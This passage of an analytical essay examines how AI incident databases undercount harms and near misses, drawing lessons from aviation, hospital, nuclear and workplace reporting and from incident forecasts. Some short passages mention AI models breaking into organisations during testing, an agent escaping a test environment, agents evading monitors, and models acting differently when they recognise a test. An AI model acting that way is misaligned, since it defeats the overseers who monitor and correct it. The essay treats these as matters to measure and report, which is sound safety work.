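Abraham and colleagues conclude that no statistical model can determine the phase from AIID alone, but experts who read the incidents can. To show this, they excluded Tesla's incidents, because a human driver was supervising, and read the rest. They chose three turning points: Waymo's earliest incident in February 2016, a June 2022 collision that they took as a sign of Cruise's arrival on California's roads, and the October 2023 accident in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, after which Cruise stopped operating. These are sensible choices, but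 the readers already knew the industry's history, and one of them, Sean McGregor, started AIID. In a stricter test, experts would date the turning points in a mandatory record before seeing it. As Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, the three events mark changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how safe each car was.

### Definitions or news selection?

AIID and the state could disagree because they count different things, or because journalists cover some collisions and ignore others.

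The definitions explain many of the entries found only in AIID. AIID includes dangerous manoeuvres without a collision and incidents in states other than California. Its 75 "self-driving" incidents also include the navigation app Waze's part in a 2017 wildfire incident and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. A researcher could exclude all of these by keeping only collisions in California.

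Collisions that appear only in the state's records could generally qualify for AIID if anyone wrote about them. A robotaxi that scratches a parked car, for example, has damaged property. The main exception is a collision that the AI system did not help to cause. If a human driver hits a stationary robotaxi, the company must report the collision to the state, but AIID's editors would probably reject it.

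Abraham and colleagues don't report how many of the 793 collisions were like that. If AIID's editors would reject half of the collisions, its 75 incidents would amount to at most 19% of the remainder, and news selection would explain most of what is missing. If they would reject 80%, the figure could be as high as 47%. The true percentages must be lower, because many of the 75 incidents happened before 2019, outside California or without a collision. News selection therefore probably accounts for a large part of the shortfall. Measuring how large would require applying AIID's criteria to each collision report and checking whether the database includes the ones that pass.

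AIID's shortfall seems to vary over time, which can distort trends in a way that a constant shortfall would not. After Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, its collisions in the state's record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Self-driving incidents in AIID rose slightly over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of press coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but AIID shows no drop comparable to the one in the state's record.

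The same geographic mismatch weakens the finding that incidents per mile fell while the raw count stayed flat. Abraham and colleagues divided 39 AIID incidents by 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million, but the miles were all driven in California and some of the incidents happened elsewhere. If Waymo expanded in Phoenix and had more incidents there, California's apparent rate would go up. The flat count also covers only the four years with mileage data. Over the whole period from 2014, incidents increase by 44% about every three years in one of their models, a statistically significant trend (p = 0.007).

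### Delays

News about an AI failure can come out long after the event. Abraham and colleagues report an average delay of 170 days between a self-driving car incident and the reports about it, but a median delay of one day for deepfakes since 2021.

The average reporting delays, 170 days for self-driving cars and 17 days for deepfakes, exaggerate the difference, because a few very late reports can pull an average far above the median. The curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the self-driving delays implies a median of about 17 days. Those delays also seem to include later articles about old crashes, such as trial coverage, so the 170-day average doesn't measure how long AIID takes to open an entry. Some deepfakes may appear to be reported quickly only because nobody knows when they were made, and editors use the date someone noticed them instead.

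Reporting delays make the latest months look safer than they were. Abraham and colleagues correct for this by scaling up recent counts to allow for reports that usually arrive late. About 98% of recent deepfake incidents surface within four months, so they adjust the last four months of that series, multiplying the newest month's count by up to five. If two incidents are on record for that month, the corrected figure could be ten, and a single article about a third incident would raise it to fifteen. The newest figure, usually the one people most want to know, is therefore the least reliable in a corrected series.

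### Deepfakes, with no record to check against

For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had 296 AIID incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, but no mandatory reports and no equivalent of miles driven. As a proxy for exposure, they counted the "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake programs, halving each star's weight every two years. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for media attention.

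With both adjustments, the risk in the paper's model rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The raw count did not rise sharply until 2023. The paper calls the harm endemic and argues that it is harder to reverse than the risk from self-driving cars, because no regulator can recall software that anonymous users have already copied.

That argument is plausible, but the adjusted trend supports it only weakly. A star shows that a programmer bookmarked a tool, not that anyone made a fake with it, and the figures leave out people who use commercial apps. In a more detailed version of the model, the last eight months have the highest count in the series, 13.2 incidents a month, but their adjusted risk is close to the long-term average because the number of stars also grew. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk really fell or the stars grew faster than the incidents.

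The rise persists under many changes to the model. For instance, varying how quickly stars lose value moved its start only between September 2021 and February 2022. But every version uses the same AIID entries, so these checks can't show whether AIID recorded a larger share of deepfakes after 2022 than before.

The data for the early years are especially sparse. Abraham and colleagues compared the three months before TikTok's August 2020 policy change with the three months after, and report a significant fall in risk (p = 0.002). AIID was recording about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month at that time, so each three-month window would contain about one. One article that nobody submitted could therefore have produced much of the effect.

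### Near misses

Nearly every filter is more likely to exclude a near miss than an injury. If a robot arm swings past a worker's head, the worker may not notice, and has no injury to see a doctor about. The employer has no insurance claim to file and some reason to keep quiet. A reporter who hears about it has no victim to interview. An editor must also be convinced that the arm could easily have hit someone.

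The evidence that failed attacks and near misses go unreported is indirect. Mengesha and colleagues point out that attackers don't announce what they are doing and that failed attacks go unreported, which is one reason they could not classify the trend in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams. The companies in Chincholikar and Chawla's study mostly disclosed incidents that had cost them money or led to legal proceedings, and a near miss usually does neither. Anthropic reached two of the organisations that its models had broken into during testing, and neither had noticed, so victims surely overlook many failed break-ins too.

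Robotaxis are an exception because strangers film them. A video of one driving on the wrong side of the road may get more attention than a passenger's bruised knee, and AIID's broad rule for unsafe manoeuvres would include the video. Near misses by self-driving cars may therefore be much better covered than those in warehouses or hospitals.

A low reporting rate also has more room to rise. In the invented table at the start of this section, 90% of recorded crash injuries are disclosed, so better disclosure could raise the number of entries by at most a ninth. Only 30% of near misses are disclosed. If a widely publicised scare made people twice as likely to disclose them, the recorded number of near misses would double, even if the cars drove exactly as before.

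None of this gives a reporting rate for near misses. Estimating one would require a second set of near-miss reports collected directly from the people involved, as in voluntary reporting schemes in aviation and medicine.

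## What near-miss reporting shows in other industries

Aviation has collected near-miss reports from the people involved since 1976, when the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* traces the idea partly to two events in 1974. In October, a United Airlines crew had a close call that the company shared only internally. In December, TWA Flight 514 crashed under similar circumstances. The United close call wasn't enough to calculate an accident rate, but other airlines could have used it to warn their pilots if United had shared it.

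### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report anything they believe compromised safety. NASA runs the system, and the FAA helps pay for it. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, argue that this helped win people's trust, because NASA does not regulate airlines and cannot punish anyone.

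The FAA also offers limited protection from penalties. It may still find that someone who filed a report broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence if they meet four conditions:

- they broke the rule by accident
- the event did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years
- they sent the report within ten days of the event, or of when they should have become aware of it

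Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They combine reports about the same event and may phone a report's sender. NASA later removes all names and destroys the original report. If a report describes a hazard, NASA can alert whoever can fix it, though it can't order them to act. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather and move it closer to the runway. By the end of that year, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts.

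### Why the totals are not rates

ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. Reports fell 39% when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, then rose 62% as passengers returned. The monthly average has grown from about 400 reports in the early years to 8,841 in 2023 because there are more flights and reporting has become easier, not because flying has become 22 times as dangerous.

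ASRS reports are voluntary, so they can't show how common a problem is. The FAA advises against using them to determine trends, because some people don't know about the system and others have little motivation to report. The reports may also be inaccurate, since even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. NASA warns users of its *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports. It attaches a similar warning to a set of 50 reports about drones, according to Business Jet Traveler's *Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report*.

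The protection from penalties probably affects which events people report. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has a strong reason to file a report, while one who had a close call without breaking a rule gains no protection by filing. If the FAA punished violations more harshly, the number of reports could rise without any change in how people fly.

One of the system's counting rules can also make safety appear to improve when it is getting worse. NASA forwards reports about accidents to the accident investigators instead of processing them, as FAA's *Business Rules* explains, so a close call that ends in a collision is not counted as a near miss. Fewer than 20% of the reports NASA receives enter the public database, so a trend there also depends on which reports the analysts select.

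NASA tried to measure rates directly by surveying pilots. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that to draw valid conclusions about a whole population, researchers have to choose people by probability sampling instead of waiting for volunteers. But a survey can fail for other reasons. Wood's *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (2009) reported that reviewers advised against using NASA's survey data to measure rates or trends.

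### Thousands of close approaches near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, then searched for earlier warnings. Its report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), gives the number of close calls near the airport in six reporting systems. The figures cover close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes, except the one from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) database, which covers near midair collisions of any kind.

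| Reporting system | Period | Close calls | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports through airlines | February 2020 – October 2024 | 85 | 17.9 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 – March 2024 | 90 | 8.2 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 – August 2023 | 26 | 2.1 |
| ASRS public database | 1988 – 2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| FAA's near-midair-collision database | January 1987 – March 2021 | 30 | 0.9 |
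| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 – February 2025 | 0 | 0 |

The airlines' programme recorded about 20 times as many close calls a year as the public ASRS database. The FAA stopped adding to its own public database in 2021 because of a software change, so that database listed no near midair collisions for the years just before the accident. The Army's count of zero isn't reassuring either, because its pilots didn't have to report near misses and it didn't collect flight data from its helicopters to check for them.

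Radar recorded far more close approaches than people reported. Analysts examined 944,179 commercial operations at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024 and counted how often a commercial aeroplane and a helicopter came within certain distances of each other.

| Sideways distance | Vertical distance | Events | Share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile (1.85 km) | Under 400 feet | 15,214 | 1 in 62 |
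| Under 600 feet | Under 400 feet | 210 | 1 in 4,500 |
| Under 1,500 feet | Under 200 feet | 85 | 1 in 11,000 |

The first rule gives 179 times as many events as the last. It includes many flights in which the pilots may have seen each other and kept a legal distance, because the radar data can't show whether they did. The last rule comes closer to what most people would call a near miss, but it excludes an aeroplane and a helicopter 250 feet apart vertically, even if one is directly above the other. The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) says that the first estimates the investigators received conflicted with later ones.

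An average can be confusing even when only one counting rule is used. Another radar system recorded 348 encounters within 500 feet between January 2018 and February 2025, which the NTSB reports as 5.6 a month. That average implies about 62 months of data, but the period covers 86, so about two years of data seem to be missing.

One of the most objective measures made the airport look safer than average. Airliners carry a system that issues instructions to climb or descend if another aircraft gets too close. Near the airport, it issued 13.9 such instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide. But the system does not issue them to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, because it would produce too many false alarms there, and the collision happened at 278 feet. A forecaster who ranked airports by this measure would have put this one 114th out of 257 and missed the danger, because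 the system's rule excluded the altitudes where the danger was greatest.

### From recording close calls to acting on them

Between June 2022 and May 2025, an automated FAA system flagged 874 encounters around Reagan National Airport (DCA) for review. FAA staff classified none of them as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls during that time. Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the reviews were subjective and focused largely on whether anyone had broken the rules rather than on how dangerous the encounter was.

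The people who could have reduced the risk often lacked the data. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, had no access to the radar records of close encounters. The Army did not take part in the FAA's data-sharing programme, and most helicopter operators did not know they had set off alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it found out.

Some controllers had nevertheless identified a hotspot where the collision later happened. A group at the control tower proposed moving or removing the nearby part of the helicopter route, but the FAA's air traffic organisation resisted. The NTSB's account of the probable cause included the FAA's failure to evaluate the available data and to act on recommendations.

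A higher reporting rate would probably not have prevented the accident, since the FAA already had thousands of radar records and a specific proposal from its own staff. The most important fact, which no one needed a count to see, was that a helicopter flying over the river's eastern bank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach to runway 33. The FAA's rules required a yearly review of such routes, which could have revealed this, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had done one.

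The right warnings are easier to pick out after an accident. Controllers at the airport often heard automatic conflict alerts, and Homendy cites research estimating that 81% to 87% of such alerts are a nuisance. Recording every possible near miss can therefore make people less likely to notice a serious one. The NTSB has recommended an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database, which would at least let analysts compare places and years under the same rule.

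### How many harms hospitals record

In medicine, researchers can check incident reports against patients' records. The US health department's inspector general did this for patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Its report *Adverse Events in Hospitals* found that about 25% of the hospital patients it studied suffered harm in October 2018, compared with 27% in October 2008.

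The inspectors then asked the hospitals whether they had recorded these events. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), the 2018 sample included 770 patients and 299 harm events, and 154 hospitals returned surveys about 266 of the events. The hospitals had not recorded 49% of them, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%.

| Stage | Events |
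|---|---|
| Harm events that the surveys covered | 266 |
| Events that hospitals had definitely recorded | 94 |
| Recorded events that they also had to report externally | 15 |
| Events of this last kind that they did report | 5 |

The last three figures come from HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. A regulator relying on the required reports would have known about five of the 266 events. Most of the gap between 94 and five comes from the regulators' own counting rules, which did not require hospitals to report 79 of the 94 events.

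Staff also apply their own counting rules. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that in many cases, hospitals had not recorded an event because staff did not consider it harm or because recording such events was not standard practice. More reminders to report harm would do little to get a nurse to record a complication that he or she regards as a normal part of treatment.

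Voluntary reports alone can miss even more. In 2011, David Classen and colleagues compared several ways of finding harm in 795 patient records from three US hospitals. One was a "trigger tool", in which reviewers look for clues such as the use of an antidote and then check whether harm occurred. Together, the methods found 393 harmful events. The trigger tool found 354 of these, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found four, or 1%.

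### When more reports mean better reporting

An earlier HHS OIG study, published in 2012, found that hospitals had missed 86% of harm events, according to Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026). Hospitals therefore recorded 14% of harm events in the earlier study and between 35% and 51% in the later one, depending on how the unclear cases are counted.

These figures show how a count can rise while patients become slightly safer. Suppose, for simplicity, that every harmed patient suffers one harmful event.

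| Per 1,000 patients | 2008 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed | 270 | 250 |
| Share of events recorded | 14% | 35% to 51% |
| Events recorded | 38 | 88 to 128 |

The number of recorded events would have more than doubled, and possibly more than tripled, while the number of patients harmed fell by 7%. Some of the increase may have occurred because inspectors in the later study counted other surveillance systems as well as incident reports. Hospitals may therefore have improved less than the capture rates suggest.

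A higher count can mean better reporting, but hospitals in England that reported more incidents were not clearly safer. In 2015, Ann-Marie Howell and colleagues analysed a decade of incident reports from acute hospitals and found no significant link between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate or patient satisfaction. Hospitals with more reports faced fewer legal claims per bed, and staff reported more where they trusted that their reports would stay confidential. Death rates are a crude measure of safety because they depend heavily on how ill the patients are, so the study doesn't prove that reporting has no effect. But it gives no reason to rank hospitals with more reports as either safer or more dangerous.

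A hospital that reviews a random sample of patient records every year can estimate what share of harms its staff report and correct its count. If it receives 200 reports and its reviewers find that staff report a fifth of all harms, about 1,000 harms occurred. Near misses are harder to check this way, because a nurse who notices the wrong drug just before giving it may leave no trace in the patient's record.

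### How nuclear regulators weight precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not treat all precursors as equal. Since 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, its Accident Sequence Precursor programme has estimated how close individual events came to damaging a reactor's core. The analysis has five steps:

1. The plant's operator reports a fault or an unplanned event to the regulator.
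2. Analysts set aside events that clearly posed very little risk.
3. For each remaining event, they use a risk model of the plant, which sets out the combinations of failures that could damage the core. They treat equipment that failed as certain to fail and give equipment that worked its usual chance of failing.
4. They multiply the probabilities along each path to core damage and add up the paths. The result is the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the event would have ended in core damage given what had already gone wrong.
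5. They classify the event as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

In an invented example, a plant loses power from the grid while one of its two backup generators is under repair. The other generator starts, and nobody is hurt. Suppose a generator fails 5% of the time when needed, and that if both are out of action, there is a 10% chance that staff can't restore power before the core is damaged. The loss of grid power and the broken generator have already happened, so each has a probability of 1:

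1 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

The event had a one in 200 chance of damaging the core, which makes it a significant precursor. If both generators had been in working order, and failed independently of each other, the result would have been:

1 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00025

That is one in 4,000. A yes-or-no rule would count each power cut as one near miss, although the first was 20 times as dangerous as the second.

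The programme also covers faults that never lead to an emergency. Suppose the generator is broken for 73 days, a fifth of a year, but the grid stays on. If the plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year on average, the fault adds this much to the probability of core damage:

0.03 × 0.2 × (0.005 − 0.00025) = 0.0000285

This is about one in 35,000, high enough to make the fault a precursor. A rule that requires an event would not count the fault. AIID's editors would probably call a comparable weakness in an AI system an "issue".

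Weighting precursors by their chance of ending in core damage, instead of counting them, can reverse a trend. In this invented example, each minor precursor has a one in 100,000 chance of ending in core damage, and the serious precursor is the power cut with a broken generator.

| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor precursors | 100 | 19 |
| Serious precursors | 0 | 1 |
| Yes-or-no count | 100 | 20 |
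| Sum of the probabilities | 0.001 | 0.00519 |

The count falls by 80%, while the sum of the probabilities rises more than fivefold.

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The regulator estimated that this and other faults at the plant had raised the probability of core damage by about six in 1,000. Weighting precursors by this probability matters because the case would add nothing to a count of realised harm and only one to a simple count of precursors.

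AIID usually excludes an event if one of the system's own safeguards worked. The nuclear method includes the event and weights it by how likely the safeguard was to fail, so an event stopped by a very reliable safeguard counts for almost nothing. This seems a better way to treat safeguards, provided someone can estimate how reliable they are.

The FAA's automated system for finding dangerous encounters also starts by giving each encounter a risk score, based on how close the two aircraft are, how close they are likely to get and how fast they are approaching each other. Reviewers then sorted the 874 encounters flagged near Washington into near midair collisions and everything else, and classified none of them as near midair collisions.

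Weighting depends on a good model, however. If the model omits a way for the core to overheat, an event that nearly causes overheating that way will get too little weight. When analysts improve a model, they may have to recalculate the weights of old events to keep them comparable with new ones.

### Heinrich's ratio and its critics

Workplace safety has a much simpler way to infer the number of large events from the number of small ones. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, the insurance manager Herbert Heinrich claimed that for every accident with a major injury, there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Companies have used versions of this ratio, known as Heinrich's triangle, ever since. If the ratio were fixed, a factory with 600 harmless accidents would have, on average, two accidents with major injuries, and halving the harmless accidents would halve the major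 ones.

Some evidence suggests that near misses and injuries have similar causes. In a 2004 study, Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf compared the causes of near misses, damage and injuries on British railways. Only 3 of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency across the three groups. If near misses and injuries share most of their causes, fixing the causes of near misses should also prevent injuries. Wei and Heim also cite industry research in which reducing near misses reduced harm, and an estimate that near misses in medicine are up to 300 times as common as harm.

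None of this shows that the ratio is constant. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Those figures imply at least 82 harmless incidents and 18 minor ones for each major one, which is compatible with many ratios, and they cover only what staff chose to report. The ratio can also change greatly with the definition of a close approach. In the radar data from Washington, there were 15,214 close approaches for one collision under the widest rule and 85 under the narrowest, compared with 300 in Heinrich's ratio.

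Nobody can check Heinrich's own figures. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer who spent years reviewing his work, could not find the original records.

The most damaging objection is that minor and fatal accidents often have different causes. In the United States, transport accidents cause more than a third of deaths at work, while many of the injuries that keep people at home are strains from lifting or falls on level ground, and preventing those injuries would not prevent the transport deaths. In Finland's construction industry, Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen found that rates of fatal and non-fatal accidents moved in opposite directions. Changes in the reporting of minor accidents could explain some of that, but the number reported would still have been a poor guide to deaths.

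Relying on counts of minor injuries can also hide the risk of a disaster. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers treated a low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the site was becoming safer. But injuries such as slips and cuts had little to do with the risk that a tower full of petrol components would overflow.

A total that combines different kinds of events can mislead. Suppose a warehouse has 3,000 minor cuts and 100 forklift near misses a year, and that one in 100,000 cuts leads to a death, compared with one in 100 forklift near misses.

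| Invented example | Before glove campaign | After glove campaign | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts | 3,000 | 1,500 | −50% |
| Forklift near misses | 100 | 100 | none |
| Total | 3,100 | 1,600 | −48% |
| Expected deaths | 1.03 | 1.015 | −1.5% |

By Heinrich's logic, the managers would expect nearly half as many deaths after the campaign. The actual improvement is 1.5%, because almost all the danger comes from the forklifts. Heinrich stated his ratio for accidents of the same kind, which is more defensible than applying it to everything that goes wrong on a site. But even for one kind of accident, near-miss counts are evidence of a trend in harm only if the ratio of near misses to harmful accidents stays stable.

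### What transfers to AI

Wei and Heim compare incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Eight of the nine have official or industry systems as well as independent databases. Many systems accept both near misses and harms, but near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. Wei and Heim find wide agreement that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, since they did no harm.

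The US railway regulator modelled a confidential reporting scheme on aviation's ASRS, and NASA runs both. But only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they considered the scheme ineffective. A forecaster who compared the number of close calls reported in rail and aviation would therefore mainly be measuring differences in participation.

AI companies may be even harder to persuade. They compete intensely and have been reluctant to share details of their models. Unions help run some of the aviation programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. Wei and Heim also worry that a close partnership with a regulator could give AI companies too much influence over it.

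Aviation and nuclear regulators can also list everyone who ought to report, because airlines and nuclear plants need licences. A harmful chatbot answer may involve the company that trained the model, another that built an app with it and a user in a third country, and each may know only part of what happened. Pesticides may be a closer comparison than aviation, because their harm is spread across farms, homes and food supplies. Wei and Heim describe pesticide reports coming from workers, doctors, laboratories and poison centres, with several government agencies sharing the data.

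Exposure is easier to measure in these industries too. The analysts in Washington could divide close approaches by 944,179 operations, and hospitals know how many patients they treat. AI companies have equivalent data on conversations and agents' tasks but publish little of it. Even with more data, rates would be harder to interpret because conversations vary more than landings do. One may be a request for a recipe, while another may give an agent access to a bank account.

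The model of how accidents develop is the hardest thing to transfer to AI. Engineers can calculate how long a reactor can go without cooling, and two aircraft 200 feet apart are in danger whoever is flying them. There is no comparable way to work out how close an AI agent's failed attempt came to disaster. The answer may depend on what the agent would have done next, and its successor might behave differently.

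AI developers can repeat a dangerous situation more easily than nuclear engineers can. If a monitor stops an agent that tries to use stolen credentials, the developer could rerun the same task 1,000 times in a sealed environment. If the agent gets past the monitor in 20 of those runs, the developer could give the original event a weight of 2%. This would be more informative than counting one near miss, but the weight would apply only to that model, task and monitor. It would also be misleading if the model behaved differently because it recognised the test.

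Legal definitions can also create loopholes. Wei and Heim describe US states that exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules. Companies then failed to report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. An AI law that exempted near misses stopped by a safeguard could create a similar loophole if companies could decide what counted as a safeguard.

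### Learning without a rate

Engineers can learn from a near miss without knowing how common it is. The FAA considers data from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) unsuitable for measuring most trends but potentially very effective for identifying hazards and accident precursors. One pilot's report about a confusing chart is enough reason to check the chart, and any error in it needs correcting regardless of how many other pilots noticed it.

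The same argument applies to AI. If an agent escapes from a test environment through a badly configured server, other developers can check their own servers as soon as they hear about it, without knowing how many agents have tried. The United crew's close call in 1974 was useful information in the same way, but it stayed inside one company.

Unlike a system designed to measure risk, one designed for learning would need detailed accounts, protection for the people who send them and a quick way to warn others. Its operators would do better to track how many warnings led to a repair than how many reports arrived. Wei and Heim note that few systems succeed at both learning and holding companies to account, because the threat of penalties discourages reporting. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes.

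Measuring risk requires a known reporting rate, which other industries have sometimes been able to estimate. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. At least ten other sources supplement the main reporting system, and a bird strike often leaves damage or remains that someone can find later. Most AI near misses leave no physical evidence, but many are recorded in logs.

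Automated searches of those logs could find events that nobody reported, as radar did near Washington. Developers would still need human reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A developer could also have reviewers read a random sample of logs each month, as hospital inspectors read patients' records, and publish the share of near misses that the usual system had failed to catch. Forecasters could then correct the count for changes in the reporting rate.

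## Forecasts made from incident counts

AI developers don't routinely publish random samples of their logs, so people who forecast AI incidents have to start from the uncorrected counts in public databases. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) used AIM data from January 2018 to October 2024, which included both incidents and hazards. The busiest month, in early 2024, had 844 entries. They set out three scenarios for 2030: more than 2,500 entries a month, about 1,000, and fewer than at the time of the forecast.

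Cebrian and colleagues expected reports about general-purpose AI models to exceed what supervisory authorities could handle, and they simulated different ways of deciding which reports to deal with first. Including hazards and ignoring exposure made sense for studying workload, because officials have to read a report before they know whether it describes any harm. The same numbers are a much weaker guide to how much harm AI will do.

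### How exponential smoothing works

The forecast used exponential smoothing, a standard way of extending a series into the future. It estimates the current level of the series as an average of all past months, with the most weight on recent ones. When a new count arrives, the forecaster updates the level:

new level = α × new count + (1 − α) × old level

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, the newest month gets half of the weight, the month before it a quarter, and the month before that an eighth. A higher α makes the estimate react faster to real changes, but also to noise.

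This simple version predicts the same number for every future month. A common extension also tracks the trend, meaning the typical change from one month to the next:

new level = α × new count + (1 − α) × (old level + old trend)

new trend = β × (new level − old level) + (1 − β) × old trend

The forecast for *h* months ahead is the latest level plus *h* times the latest trend, so a small difference in the trend has a large effect on a long forecast. If two forecasts start from the same level in October 2024 but their trends differ by 20 entries a month, they will differ by almost 1,500 by December 2030, 74 months later. This is about the gap between the highest and middle scenarios for 2030.

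A break in the series can distort a forecast even more. Suppose a monitor has recorded 600 entries every month for years, and new software then cuts the monthly count to 400. With α and β both at 0.5, the level drops to 500 and the trend to −50. The forecast for a year later is 500 − 12 × 50, or −100 entries. If the new software had raised the count to 800, the forecast would be 1,300. A few more months of data would correct the trend in both cases, but a forecast made soon after the switch would be badly wrong.

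The OECD changed AIM's software in November 2024, just after Cebrian and colleagues' data ended. The change therefore did not distort their trend, but it affects any comparison of their forecast with later counts.

### The forecast and AIM's later counts

Stanford HAI reported a peak of 435 a month in January 2026, after filtering AIM's data to show only incidents. The old peak of 844 also includes hazards. So although the new peak is about half the old one, the difference doesn't show that the lowest scenario is coming true.

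| Count | Includes hazards? | Software | Entries a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in Cebrian and colleagues' data, early 2024 | Yes | Old | 844 |
| Peak in Stanford HAI's chart, January 2026 | No | New | 435 |
| January 2026 with hazards added (estimate) | Yes | New | About 690 |
| Average from 30 June to 3 December 2026 (estimate) | Yes | New | About 670 |

The third row assumes that hazards made up 37% of entries in January 2026, their share of the whole record that spring. The last row uses the running total of incidents and hazards on AIM's front page, which rose from about 16,133 on 30 June to about 19,565 on 3 December, an increase of 3,432 in 156 days. Some of that increase may come from changes to older entries, since the OECD is still relabelling them.

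The two estimates are fairly close, and both are below 844. But we can't conclude that AIM records fewer events than it did in early 2024, because the new software might have given a different count for early 2024.

The old peak has probably shrunk, judging by Stanford HAI's chart of monthly incidents from 2020 to January 2026. The chart peaks at 435 in its final month, so every month of early 2024 had fewer than 435 incidents when Stanford HAI took the data. For the old peak month still to have 844 entries, at least 410 of them, or 49%, would have to be hazards. Hazards make up 37% of entries across the record, so a month with that many would be unusual, though possible.

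*How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), a question on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, quotes AIM's health care counts of 59 incidents and hazards for February to May 2024 and 103 for the same months of 2025. These figures show no sign of a peak in early 2024, but one sector can't establish whether incidents peaked then overall.

Nobody can score the published forecast fairly against the current series, even in 2030. A fair comparison would need to run new articles through the OECD's old software, or through an approximation rebuilt from the OECD's archived description of the old method. Researchers could also apply the same smoothing method to the relabelled data up to October 2024 and see how well it predicts 2025 and 2026. That would test the method, but not the figures of 1,000 and 2,500.

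If the old and new counts were comparable, the highest scenario would still be possible. To rise from 670 a month to 2,500 by the end of 2030, the count would have to grow by about 39% a year. Reaching 1,000 would take growth of about 11% a year. AIID's yearly total grew by more than 50% in both 2024 and 2025.

### Late entries and restated years

AIM collects nearly all of its articles within four days, so its past totals change mainly when the OECD relabels entries. AIID's past totals change because its editors keep adding old incidents.

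| Year of the incidents | Early count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 123 (16 January 2024) | 149 (AI Index, 2025 edition) |
| 2024 | 233 (AI Index, 2025 edition) | 233 (AI Index, 2026 edition) |
| 2025 | 362 (AI Index, 2026 edition) | At least 399 (after additions in May to July 2026) |

The count of 123 comes from Surfshark, a cybersecurity company, and the AI Index's 2024 edition gave the same total. A year later, the total for 2023 had risen by 21%.

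The 2024 total was 233 in both editions, which is odd. A new count would match the old one only if AIID's editors had added no incidents from 2024 in about a year, or had removed as many as they added. The 2026 edition seems more likely to have reused the earlier figure. If so, 233 and 362 are both early counts, and the 55% growth between them is a reasonable estimate. If 233 was a new count, the true growth was probably higher, because editors had had less time to add incidents from 2025 than from 2024.

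The growth from 2023 to 2024 has the same problem. The 2025 edition's 56% compares an early count of 233 for 2024 with a 2023 total of 149 that editors had been adding to for a year. The early counts for the two years, 123 and 233, give growth of 89%. Growth therefore looks steady in the published figures, at 56% and then 55%, but appears to slow from 89% to 55% in the early counts. Even the early counts are not perfectly matched, because Surfshark took its copy 16 days after the end of the year and the AI Index may have waited longer.

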